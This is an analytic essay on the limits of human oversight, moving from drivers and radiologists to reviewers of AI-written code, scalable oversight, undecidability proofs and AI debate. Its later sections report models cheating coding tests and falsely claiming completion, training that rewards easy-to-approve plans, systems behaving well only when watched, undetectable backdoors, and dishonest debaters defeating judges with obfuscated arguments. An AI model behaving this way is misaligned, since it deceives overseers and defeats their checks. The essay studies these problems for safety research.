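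De Winter and colleagues cite a count of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from a Level 3 system. These experiments measure how drivers respond to a request, so they leave out the hardest part of Level 2 supervision, noticing the problem. Taking the wheel is also quicker than working out what to do. According to Koopman, a driver can begin a simple, expected response in a fraction of a second, but one who has mentally tuned out may need tens of seconds to understand the situation again. An uneventful drive can turn fatal in five or ten seconds.

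Discussions of Level 3 systems typically assume that drivers need 10 to 30 seconds' notice. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 300 metres in 10 seconds and 900 metres in 30, so the system would have to detect its own coming failure that far ahead. A Level 2 system doesn't have to detect it, because that is the driver's responsibility.

However, automation does not always make drivers less aware. De Winter and colleagues report that it improves situation awareness in some experiments, particularly when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. They think drivers who don't have to steer may have more attention to spare for the road. The effect seems to depend on how drivers use that attention, and many use it for things other than the road. In one study of commercial systems, drivers felt comfortable doing other tasks despite encountering dangerous events, such as automation that failed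 silently.

### Do people lose the skill?

The evidence for skill loss is weaker than Bainbridge's argument might suggest. To show that automation erodes a skill, researchers would have to have one group of operators stop working by hand for a long time while another kept practising, and few people would agree to that. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand in a flight simulator than long-haul pilots. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and de Winter and colleagues warn against firm conclusions.

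In 1958, Ammons and colleagues trained 300 people to keep a model plane level and pointing straight ahead, then tested different groups after breaks ranging from a day to two years. After a year or more, people performed worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. Other studies found that people forget sequences of separate steps more readily than continuous control tasks like this one.

Fifteen minutes is short enough to make refresher training practical, but far too long for a driver who must act within seconds. The experiment also studied people who already had the skill. No experiment on forgetting can settle Bainbridge's worry that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on what they had learned by running the plants by hand, and that later generations would never learn it.

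### AI agents

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Some of their evidence concerns people who supervise agents, including a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers also described feeling distant from code they had to review. In other studies, chatbot users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. People adopt these shortcuts because they work most of the time.

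Their claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" goes further. They support it with research on older automation and with what they call initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. But writing an essay with help is a different task from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors a person misses. Months of approving an agent's work could plausibly make someone worse at judging it, but a direct test would have to follow the same overseers over time.

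Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a plan because it reads well, and the developer treats the approval as a sign of success when training the next version. The model then learns to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, which makes careless approval more likely. This can happen without anyone intending it whenever developers reward approval instead of correct action. They present the loop as a risk and have not observed it in a deployed system.

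One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user must follow a long plan as it unfolds. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, especially if they regularly see the agent's mistakes.

### Remedies aimed at the watcher

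Warning people that the machine makes mistakes is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't seem to work well. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even when told the system was unreliable. The teachers in Dong and colleagues' planted-error test also knew the AI judge could be wrong, but they challenged fewer than half of the planted errors.

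Carmakers can monitor the driver's attention instead of just asking for it. Early systems measured force on the steering wheel, and drivers fooled them by attaching objects to it. Cameras can track the eyes, but some drivers wear sunglasses or hold a phone above the wheel so they seem to be watching the road. Koopman wants the car not only to sound an alarm but also to drive more cautiously while the driver is inattentive, and to stop safely if she doesn't respond. In one of the first fatal crashes of a partly automated car, the driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to hold the wheel.

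Koopman bases his argument for monitoring drivers on what is known about complacency, and he doesn't offer measurements of how many crashes monitoring prevents. A camera also shows only where drivers are looking. They may face the road while thinking about something else, just as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers.

To prevent anchoring, an organisation can require overseers to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer. The studies of anchoring give some reason to expect this to help, and Mitchell and colleagues recommend it for agents. But they don't report an effect on the number of errors caught, and they mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The requirement can also do more harm than good. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance got worse with a computer's help, because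 the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) observed a similar problem in workshops with four small groups of experts. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes or focus on borderline cases. The workshops did not test whether these strategies catch more errors.

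Training people on failures is promising, but trainers can only cover the failures they foresee. The results for experienced radiologists suggest that expertise gives some protection, although experience is not the same as a training course, and the experts in the mammography experiment still made many mistakes. Bainbridge recommended simulators for practising rare events. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she thought that training for extreme situations should teach operators general problem-solving strategies, not set responses to particular failures. Following written procedures isn't enough, because the operator is there to handle what the procedures leave out.

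Shorter shifts address the vigilance decrement directly. If attention fades after half an hour, an employer can replace the watcher before then. Mitchell and colleagues propose enforced breaks and rotation between tasks, but they don't measure whether either reduces missed errors. These measures would probably help only partly, because rest restores attention but doesn't change what the watcher has learned to expect. A well-rested driver whose car has stopped at every stop sign so far will still assume that it will stop at the next one.

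Unlike rest, seeing errors could change that expectation, so some employers might deliberately add more of them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and giving reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make a computer fail more often on purpose, since operators would see real failures and stop trusting it. A reviewer who learns afterwards that someone planted an error, however, has no reason to think less of the machine.

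Better evidence supports regularly giving the work back to the person. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, which describes a computer simulation of human monitoring, treats as established that returning control to the operator from time to time can prevent complacency. Bainbridge had suggested a short period of manual control in each shift, and in 2017 the American aviation regulator asked airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit. This remedy maintains both skill and awareness, but it gives up some of the automation's benefit and is hard to use where the machine does something the person never could.

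### A human limit or a bad arrangement?

The vigilance decrement appears to be a real human limit. Bainbridge reported it even in highly motivated people, and none of the remedies removes it. But it applies to jobs that consist of passive watching. Operators who control a process by hand notice when the values they are using behave strangely, although they may overlook changes in values they aren't using.

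Automation bias depends more on circumstances. It varied with experience in both of the radiology experiments that compared groups of readers, and in one of them it disappeared among the very experienced readers. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies found medical professionals especially prone to follow wrong suggestions when they had little information to question them with. An employer or the system's maker can change how much information they have.

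Aviation also suggests that working arrangements matter. Pilots supervise automation for hours, and flying is very safe. But airlines select and train pilots, put two of them in the cockpit and give them strict procedures, and air traffic control helps them. They also usually have more time to react than drivers do. Abbink, who wrote the driving survey with two colleagues, blames the usual problems on having car and driver take turns driving. He would have them steer together, with the driver feeling the system's guidance through the wheel. His co-author Petermeijer thinks taking turns is the better way to make roads safer. They jointly conclude that steering together works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns works better in simple ones.

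The evidence shows fixed limits on what people can do as passive watchers, but it doesn't show that every AI system must put them in that position. When people can share, slow down or practise a job, the difficulty depends largely on how the work is arranged. It comes closer to being inherent when the machine must work alone for long periods and a person must correct a rare failure within seconds. For processes that can fail that fast, Bainbridge advised making the response automatic, and not building the process at all if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

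## What makes a task hard to supervise?

Even a rested, attentive and skilled overseer can fail because of the kind of work she has to judge. She may have no clear test of a good result, or may have to wait years for the result. The work may arrive faster than she can read it, or cause irreversible harm. Some of these difficulties are part of the task and remain whether a person or a machine does it. Others come from the way a particular system does the task, and a different design could remove them.

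### Tasks without a clear test

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) places research tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no clear criteria for success, and reasonable experts may disagree.

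Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though hardly anyone could write down a rule for deciding. Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task hard to supervise when it has no clear criteria and human judgement on it is systematically wrong. One of their examples is the belief, widespread among nineteenth-century physicists, that light travels through a medium called the luminiferous aether. Physicists gave up the idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. In 1880, most experts would have agreed with a reviewer who approved a paper because it fitted the aether theory.

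The word "systematically" matters because adding reviewers can correct random mistakes but not systematic ones. If eleven reviewers work independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 75 per cent of the time. But if something about the question misleads them, so that each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 25 per cent of the time, and adding reviewers lowers that figure further.

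The lack of a criterion comes mainly from the task, since a person's opinion of what a paper implies is as hard to check as a model's. But a system's design can make a task easier or harder to check. A model that delivers a formal proof with its answer gives the overseer something crisp to check. An agent that works alone for days may be harder to oversee, because work that looks crisp can contain many fuzzy decisions. Bowkis and colleagues mention automated red teaming, in which one AI system attacks another to find its faults. The attacking agent decides which faults to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret the results. An overseer who sees only the final score can't judge those decisions.

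### Ten studies and one assumption

The main example is deciding whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. In this hypothetical case, a laboratory's current AI agents do much of the research on the next generation of agents. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming, or secretly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

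Nobody can safely put the agent in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so researchers have to measure other things. They test its honesty, examine its internal activity, or experiment on weaker models. Someone has to judge how much these results show about the agent itself. The laboratory must also combine many results into one estimate, even though those results may all be wrong for the same reason.

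Bowkis and colleagues illustrate this last problem with ten papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. They give no figures, but invented ones show how large the effect can be. Suppose the laboratory initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent is scheming. An agent that isn't scheming passes every study. If the theory is right, a scheming agent passes each study half the time. There is a 10 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes them all.

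The new agent passes all ten studies. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is scheming is now

*P* = 0.2*L* / (0.2*L* + 0.8)

where *L* is the probability that a scheming agent would pass all ten. The answer depends on how the laboratory works out *L*:

| Treatment of the ten studies | *L* | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, with no doubt about the theory | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 | 1 in 4,100 |
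| Independent, with the doubt included in each study | 0.55¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025 | 1 in 1,600 |
| All resting on the same doubtful theory | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101 | 1 in 41 |

The last row is correct, and the risk is about a hundred times what the first row suggests. In the middle row, the laboratory is still far too confident because it admits that each study could be worthless but assumes that each would fail for a different reason. A million more studies based on the same theory would leave the risk at about 1 in 41. If researchers tested the theory itself and cut the chance that it is wrong to 1 per cent, the risk would fall to about 1 in 370.

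An overseer could therefore read all ten papers, find no mistakes, and still badly underestimate the danger. She may not know what the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues point out that papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. The laboratory could base its assessment on a few key papers, but then it has to trust whoever picks them. If it breaks the question into smaller ones, or has AI systems debate it, someone still has to combine the answers.

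Shared mistakes come partly from the task, because human researchers also share theories and methods, and partly from the system, because agents with the same weights and training data are likely to make the same errors. A laboratory could use unrelated models, but that might not be enough. In Litvak's test, all 11 automated reviewers missed the same seven planted errors.

### Feedback that comes late or never

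People cope with many fuzzy tasks by waiting to see what happens. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives the example of a document about company culture, which is hard to grade but whose effects may eventually show up in the firm's profits. Similarly, it is hard to say in advance whether an idea for making AI more capable is good, but a good one eventually improves benchmark scores.

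The note describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may be a poor guide to what the drug does in the body. Some tasks have useful intermediate steps. For example, a developer can train a trading program first on virtual money, then on real money, and finally on the value of a whole company, with each step more direct and riskier than the last. The direct test of whether a superintelligent AI is safe would be to release it and see whether a catastrophe follows. According to the note, there is probably no test of safety research that is both reasonably direct and reasonably safe.

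How long feedback takes depends mostly on the task, because no design can reveal today whether a borrower will repay next year. But a faster system can do more damage before anyone notices an error. Suppose a lender needs a year of 250 working days to discover that its lending rule is bad. By then, a loan officer who approves five loans a day will have made 1,250 loans under that rule, and a program that approves 200 a day will have made 50,000.

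### Are AI errors harder to spot?

Human research also contains errors that nobody detects, and Bowkis and colleagues say so. They give five reasons why errors in AI research may be harder to spot:

- Developers train models on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and reviewers won't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
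- Agents with the same weights and training data produce results that are more closely linked than the results of different people.
- Agents produce so much research that the links between results become harder to trace, and reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.
- Future systems may use arguments that people cannot follow at all.

All five are arguments, and Bowkis and colleagues don't compare how often reviewers catch AI errors with how often they catch human ones. The measurements they cite are of how often models misbehave. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes similar behaviour, mostly on larger and harder tasks, but it reports one researcher's experience. Researchers were able to detect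 these failures, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

Researchers could measure the difference by giving the same reviewers work by people and by AI, with known errors in both, and comparing the reviewers' sensitivity to errors in each. Until someone does this, the argument from training on approval seems the most convincing, because it explains why the visible errors would disappear first. It is weaker if developers reward something other than approval, such as a result that a later experiment confirms. The argument from unfamiliar mistakes is less clear, because a strange error may be conspicuous, and people and models with different blind spots can check each other. In Dong and colleagues' test, the AI judge detected a mistake about cell division that all twelve experts had accepted.

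Four of the five reasons concern how the system does the work, so a developer could at least weaken them by changing how it trains or uses the system. Incomprehensible reasoning may be the exception. If every correct solution to a problem is beyond human understanding, no design that solves it can make its reasoning easy for people to follow.

### More than people can read

Volume is the only source of difficulty for which there is detailed workplace evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that encouraged its developers to use AI and set no limit on their use. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A merged pull request is a proposed change that has become part of the program.

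He and colleagues studied data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. They attribute a smaller increase to AI, about 1.46 times by their main estimate, but its size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools.

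The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mainly by handing review over to AI:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
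| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The total number of changes roughly tripled and the share that no person reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent, so the number of changes without human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Changes that a person commented on also took longer to merge. The slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the increase, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by having people comment on a smaller share of its changes.

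He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell by six percentage points. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change declined slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo more of the new code if it had often broken the product in obvious ways.

Stable revert rates are much weaker evidence about errors that people missed, since developers only revert a change after they notice something wrong with it. Suppose that 4 in 100 changes used to be faulty and developers reverted half of them. If 8 in 100 are now faulty and developers revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2 per cent, but the faulty changes left in the program have risen from 2 to 6 in every 100. Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of a revert, and some security flaws or untidy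 designs cause no trouble for years.

He and colleagues looked for such repairs. After an AI-written pull request, authors were more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week, but they were also more likely to open a new feature. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The researchers couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change, so they treat this result as suggestive. They report no sudden drop in quality but can't rule out harm to it.

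Evidence from other companies and projects fits the decline in review, with some qualifications. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, which suggests that it comes from a minority of very productive contributors. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without explicit review. Projects approved these contributions faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than from core members. The pattern was the opposite for code that people wrote without AI.

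A company can reduce the volume of work to be overseen by telling its agents to submit less, but Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that volume also depends on the size of the task. In his model, a task consists of many small decisions. A person must specify the unfamiliar ones, check the output and correct mistakes, and this work grows in proportion to the task's size. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and the overseer wants at least an 80 per cent chance that no error has occurred since her last check. She must check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a task of 1,000 steps. An agent that is right 99.9 per cent of the time needs only four or five checks for the same task, but about 45 for a task ten times as long.

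Liang admits that this proportionality follows almost directly from his assumptions, and his simulations only confirm this. Automatic tests or formal proofs can break it because they check the work without a person. Sampling can too, if the overseer only needs to know how often the system is wrong. A random sample of a few hundred changes gives a fair estimate of the error rate whether the system makes ten thousand changes or a million, but it can't be relied on to find the particular error that will cause an accident.

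Speed can also be a requirement of the task, as it is for the fuel injection controller, or a feature of the system. A coding agent usually works fast only because the company wants more code, and the company could slow the agent to its reviewers' pace by accepting less code.

### Errors that leave no second try

A task is harder to supervise when its errors can't be undone. People can still correct a reversible error if the first review misses it. If each review finds half of the remaining errors, four reviews leave about 6 in every 100. When the effects are permanent, only the review before the action can prevent the harm, so 50 in every 100 errors get through.

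Whether an effect is permanent often depends on the design. An agent can tidy a database by deleting old records or by moving them to an archive from which someone can restore them. But some actions are irreversible whatever the design. A doctor cannot take back a drug once the patient has absorbed it, and nobody can make information secret again once it has been published.

A serious objection to the gloomier conclusions of Bowkis and colleagues is that science and management have dealt with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks for centuries without a reliable way to grade each piece of work. Scientists test their rivals' claims and build on the ones that hold up, and companies abandon strategies that lose money. Joe Carlsmith makes part of this case in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He thinks much AI safety research resembles ordinary empirical science, which humanity has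 a good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research, because people evaluate it mostly by thinking about it, but he expects automated empirical research to help there too.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is also optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. But he thinks researchers can work around this by letting models try many ideas, filtering the findings, and having models repeatedly replicate the most interesting ones. He also points out that people only need to build an AI researcher as good as themselves, whose work they can still read and understand. That AI could then help with the harder problem of superintelligence.

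Bowkis and colleagues agree that iteration has usually corrected errors of judgement, though it works better in physics than in psychology because hypotheses in physics are easier to test. But they argue that iteration only works when people survive the errors. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the laboratory may release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the mistake, and there may be no second chance. Replication doesn't remove this risk if the models doing it share the same false assumption, as in the example of the ten studies.

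This reply applies to far fewer tasks than the objection does. A bad loan or a faulty software update rarely ends a company, and even research on AI safety consists mostly of experiments that people can repeat. A cautious laboratory that knows AI-written studies contain hidden errors might also give them little weight, and then it would waste effort rather than become overconfident. The reply is strongest for the decision to release a system much more capable than any before it. If each system differs only slightly from the last, the laboratory can find its mistakes on systems too weak to do lasting harm. But if abilities jump, or if methods that work on weaker systems fail on stronger ones, the release itself may be the first real test of the assessment.

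## Is there a proof that some systems cannot be overseen?

A proof could settle whether every possible design would be hard to oversee, which tests of existing designs can't do. Some computer scientists think they have one. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program can reliably tell whether a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person, will harm people. But other mathematical results suggest that oversight may be possible, because they show that a weak overseer can sometimes check work it could never do itself.

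### No checker works for every program

The argument builds on the halting problem, the problem of predicting whether a program will eventually finish (halt) or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can predict this correctly for every program and every input. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own code. The program would then run forever if the prediction was "halts" and stop if it was "runs forever", so the prediction would be wrong either way.

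Alfonseca and colleagues turn this into a result about harm:

1. Suppose there is a perfect harm checker. Given any program and its input, it always works out in a finite time whether running the program will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, does something harmful.
3. *T* runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if *T* halts, and otherwise does not.
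4. Running the checker on HaltHarm would reveal whether *T* halts. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, the checker would solve the halting problem. Nothing can do that, so there is no perfect harm checker.

The proof is sound, but it isn't specifically about AI or harm. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, traces the proof's core to 1953. That year, Henry Rice showed that the same limit applies to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. For example, no checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it ever prints the letter X.

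The theorem means that every checker fails on some program. Inherent difficulty, as defined earlier, would mean that the overseer fails on every design that does the job. The theorem doesn't establish this, because a maker need not choose a design that defeats the checker. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Even Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who doubts that people can control advanced AI, accepts in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

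### Choosing a program that can be checked

Alfonseca and colleagues know that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence can't belong to such a class. They assume it takes the state of the whole world as input and can run any program that a computer can run. If so, predicting its behaviour would include predicting the behaviour of arbitrary programs.

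CSER replies that engineers could build a very capable AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary. Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper and pencil can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for reasons, and we don't usually call them unpredictable in principle. CSER concedes that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice.

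Even if a superintelligence must be able to run any program, an overseer may not need to predict everything it does. The proof concerns a checker that must decide before the program runs, but oversight usually includes watching the program and stopping it. A guard watching HaltHarm could block the harmful step when the program reaches it, without working out whether *T* will halt. Recognising a harmful step and acting in time can be difficult for the reasons in the previous sections, but the theorem doesn't make it impossible.

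A checker can also be useful without being perfect. Alfonseca and colleagues say that the best anyone can hope for is a small but nonzero error rate, but those errors can all be false alarms. If an operator runs only the programs that a checker has proved safe, and rejects those it can't decide, she will lose the use of some safe programs but let no harmful ones through.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a designer could build only programs that can be checked. The designer would start with components that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For instance, an ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. An agent that calls the network in a loop might not halt,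 but its designer can stop it after a set number of steps.

If a system always halts and its inputs have a limited length, someone could in principle test it on every input, but in practice there are far too many. Even inputs of 40 eight-bit characters allow 2³²⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁶, possibilities, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a filter, a program that judges each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filter works even if nobody understands how the system produced the output.

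They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the filter's rule. A program can easily check that a number lies between 0 and 1, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises all harmful advice. For tasks like the second, the lack of a clear test is a much more immediate obstacle than the halting problem.

### Is advanced AI unmonitorable?

Yampolskiy (2023) makes a broader argument in *Unmonitorability of Artificial Intelligence* that doesn't depend on the halting problem. He calls a system monitorable to the extent that someone can predict, for any input, which advanced capabilities it might show. This standard is demanding because a single unexpected ability on a single input counts against the monitor.

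His premises range from human psychology to cryptography. Most of them support his conclusion only with a further assumption:

| Premise | What the conclusion also needs |
|---|---|
| People react too slowly and understand too little | No machine or tool can do the monitoring for them |
| New abilities appear unexpectedly as systems grow or learn | Nobody can detect or limit an ability after it appears |
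| A system may behave well while people watch it and turn on them once it is powerful enough | Every advanced system would do this, and no examination would reveal it |
| Some processes are so complex that nobody can predict them without running every step | Overseers need to predict every step, and can't run a copy in isolation |
| A malicious trainer can plant a hidden "backdoor" that changes a model's answers | Overseers must use models from trainers they don't trust |
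| A system may think partly through outside databases and other AI systems, or see possibilities for action that people don't | Nobody can restrict or record what it uses and does |
| Nobody can observe another mind's conscious experience | Overseers need to know what a system feels to judge what it does |
| There may one day be trillions of AI agents | Someone must watch each one, and nobody can limit their number |

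He also draws an analogy with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, suggesting that people must stop a system from learning to assess its state. But people can pause or copy a program, which they can't do with a subatomic particle.

The premise about backdoors is based on a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that a trainer can hide a backdoor so well that no efficient test will find it, even one with full access to the model's code. This is a serious problem for a hospital that buys a model from a stranger, but the proof doesn't rule out a company overseeing a model it has trained itself.

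Yampolskiy states his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract, he claims that people can't reliably foresee "some capabilities", which is plausible. Critics have argued that abilities that seem to appear suddenly in large language models already exist in a weaker form in smaller ones, but he answers that this doesn't help with abilities nobody tests for. Elsewhere he says that predicting unsafe effects is "likely to be impossible". By the end of the paper, he claims that less advanced agents can't monitor more advanced ones at all.

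This last claim doesn't follow from the difficulty of prediction, because overseeing a system doesn't require foreseeing everything it will do. A chess arbiter can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but she can tell immediately whether it is legal. Yampolskiy also assumes in his own suggestions that design matters. He recommends keeping a complete record of a system's reasoning from the start, and cites Alexey Turchin's argument that an AI can't hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them. If the AI is built to reason in a form people can read, its decision to hide its thoughts might be visible.

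*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to prove directly that a less intelligent agent can't predict a more intelligent one. It argues that more intelligent agents have better models of the world, so to predict one, a less intelligent agent would need to reproduce a model better than its own, which is a contradiction. But this assumes that a worse model is worse in every relevant respect, and that predicting anything useful requires reproducing the whole model. A chess arbiter needs only the rules to judge whether a grandmaster's move is legal, even if the grandmaster understands the game much better.

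### A smarter overseer can fail too

More advanced agents can't always monitor less advanced ones, though Yampolskiy also claims they can. In Arbital's Sudoku example, a system hands over only part of its solved grid, and even a more intelligent overseer can't tell whether those entries belong to a valid solution. A computer could check this on a newspaper puzzle by trying to complete the grid, so the example needs a puzzle too large for that, but one for which the overseer can still find some solution of her own. She then has to give good and bad partial answers the same score. If developers use her scores to train the system, it has no incentive to produce good answers. Seeing the whole grid solves the problem because she lacks information rather than intelligence.

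Sometimes a system cannot give its overseer a short proof that its output is acceptable. Suppose it must produce pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. Someone who finds a message can prove it is there by decoding it, but there is no short proof that a picture contains none. The overseer could watch how the system made the picture, but she would then need to understand the system's internal workings. A comment on the Arbital page suggests that the real problem is how to obtain the arguments against an answer. One way is to reward a second system for finding them.

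### Settling a long dispute with a short check

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend opposite answers before a weaker judge, and developers reward the winner. The debaters narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check, so she doesn't have to solve the problem herself.

Suppose two programs add the same 1,024 numbers, and Program A gets 51,200 while Program B gets 51,300. A judge asks each for its running total after 512 numbers. Both give 25,600, so the dispute is in the second half. After 768 numbers, A gives 38,400 and B gives 38,500, so the judge can ignore everything after that point. Each round halves the disputed stretch, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten rounds reduce it to one number. The programs might agree that the total after 700 numbers is 35,010 and that the next number is 43, but A gets 35,053 and B gets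 35,153. The judge adds 43 to 35,010 and rules for A.

She has checked one step out of 1,024 without knowing the correct total. With a million numbers, she would need only 20 rounds. A dishonest program can't avoid being caught by giving false running totals too. If its opponent always gives the true total, each round leaves a stretch that starts with an agreed figure and ends with a disputed one, so the dishonest program must have made a false step somewhere in that stretch.

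Debates about real work would narrow the question less mechanically. In one imaginary dispute over a large change to a program, the debaters end up disagreeing about which version of a code library the company has installed, which the judge can look up without understanding the change.

The 2018 debate proposal showed that, in theory, debate lets a judge with limited computing time settle any problem in the class PSPACE if both debaters have unlimited computing power (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time*). PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE includes many problems the judge could never solve alone, although nobody has proved it.

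Their own paper calculates how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down the result of every elementary step, and the other points to a step that is wrong. The judge reads that step's number and checks its two inputs and output. For a computation of *s* steps on single bits, she needs to read at most log₂ *s* + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million steps.

### What debate assumes

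Real AI systems don't have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would. The number of human judgements also stays fixed as the problem grows. A person checking a legal contract would read the same small number of sentences whether the contract had ten pages or a thousand.

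In these theorems, the right answer is the one that human judgements would support if people could make every judgement the task involves. Debate can reduce how much a person has to judge, and the 2023 paper allows for judges whose answers vary randomly, but debate would still pass on a systematic mistake such as the physicists' belief in the aether.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate also requires the two systems to have equal abilities and one of them to be truthful. The original proposal acknowledged that debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. If a model can tell a convincing lie more easily than its opponent can expose it, rewarding the winner may train both to lie.

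### Flaws that nobody can find

A lie may be hard to refute even when everyone knows it is a lie. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither side can locate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), following an earlier discussion by Beth Barnes.

A dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. A quick calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, shows that the number is not prime, but no one knows an efficient way for ordinary computers to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into 1,024 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Its opponent knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which, and will probably choose a range with no factor in it. The dishonest debater divides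 that range again, and eventually the judge checks a small range, finds nothing wrong and rules for the dishonest debater.

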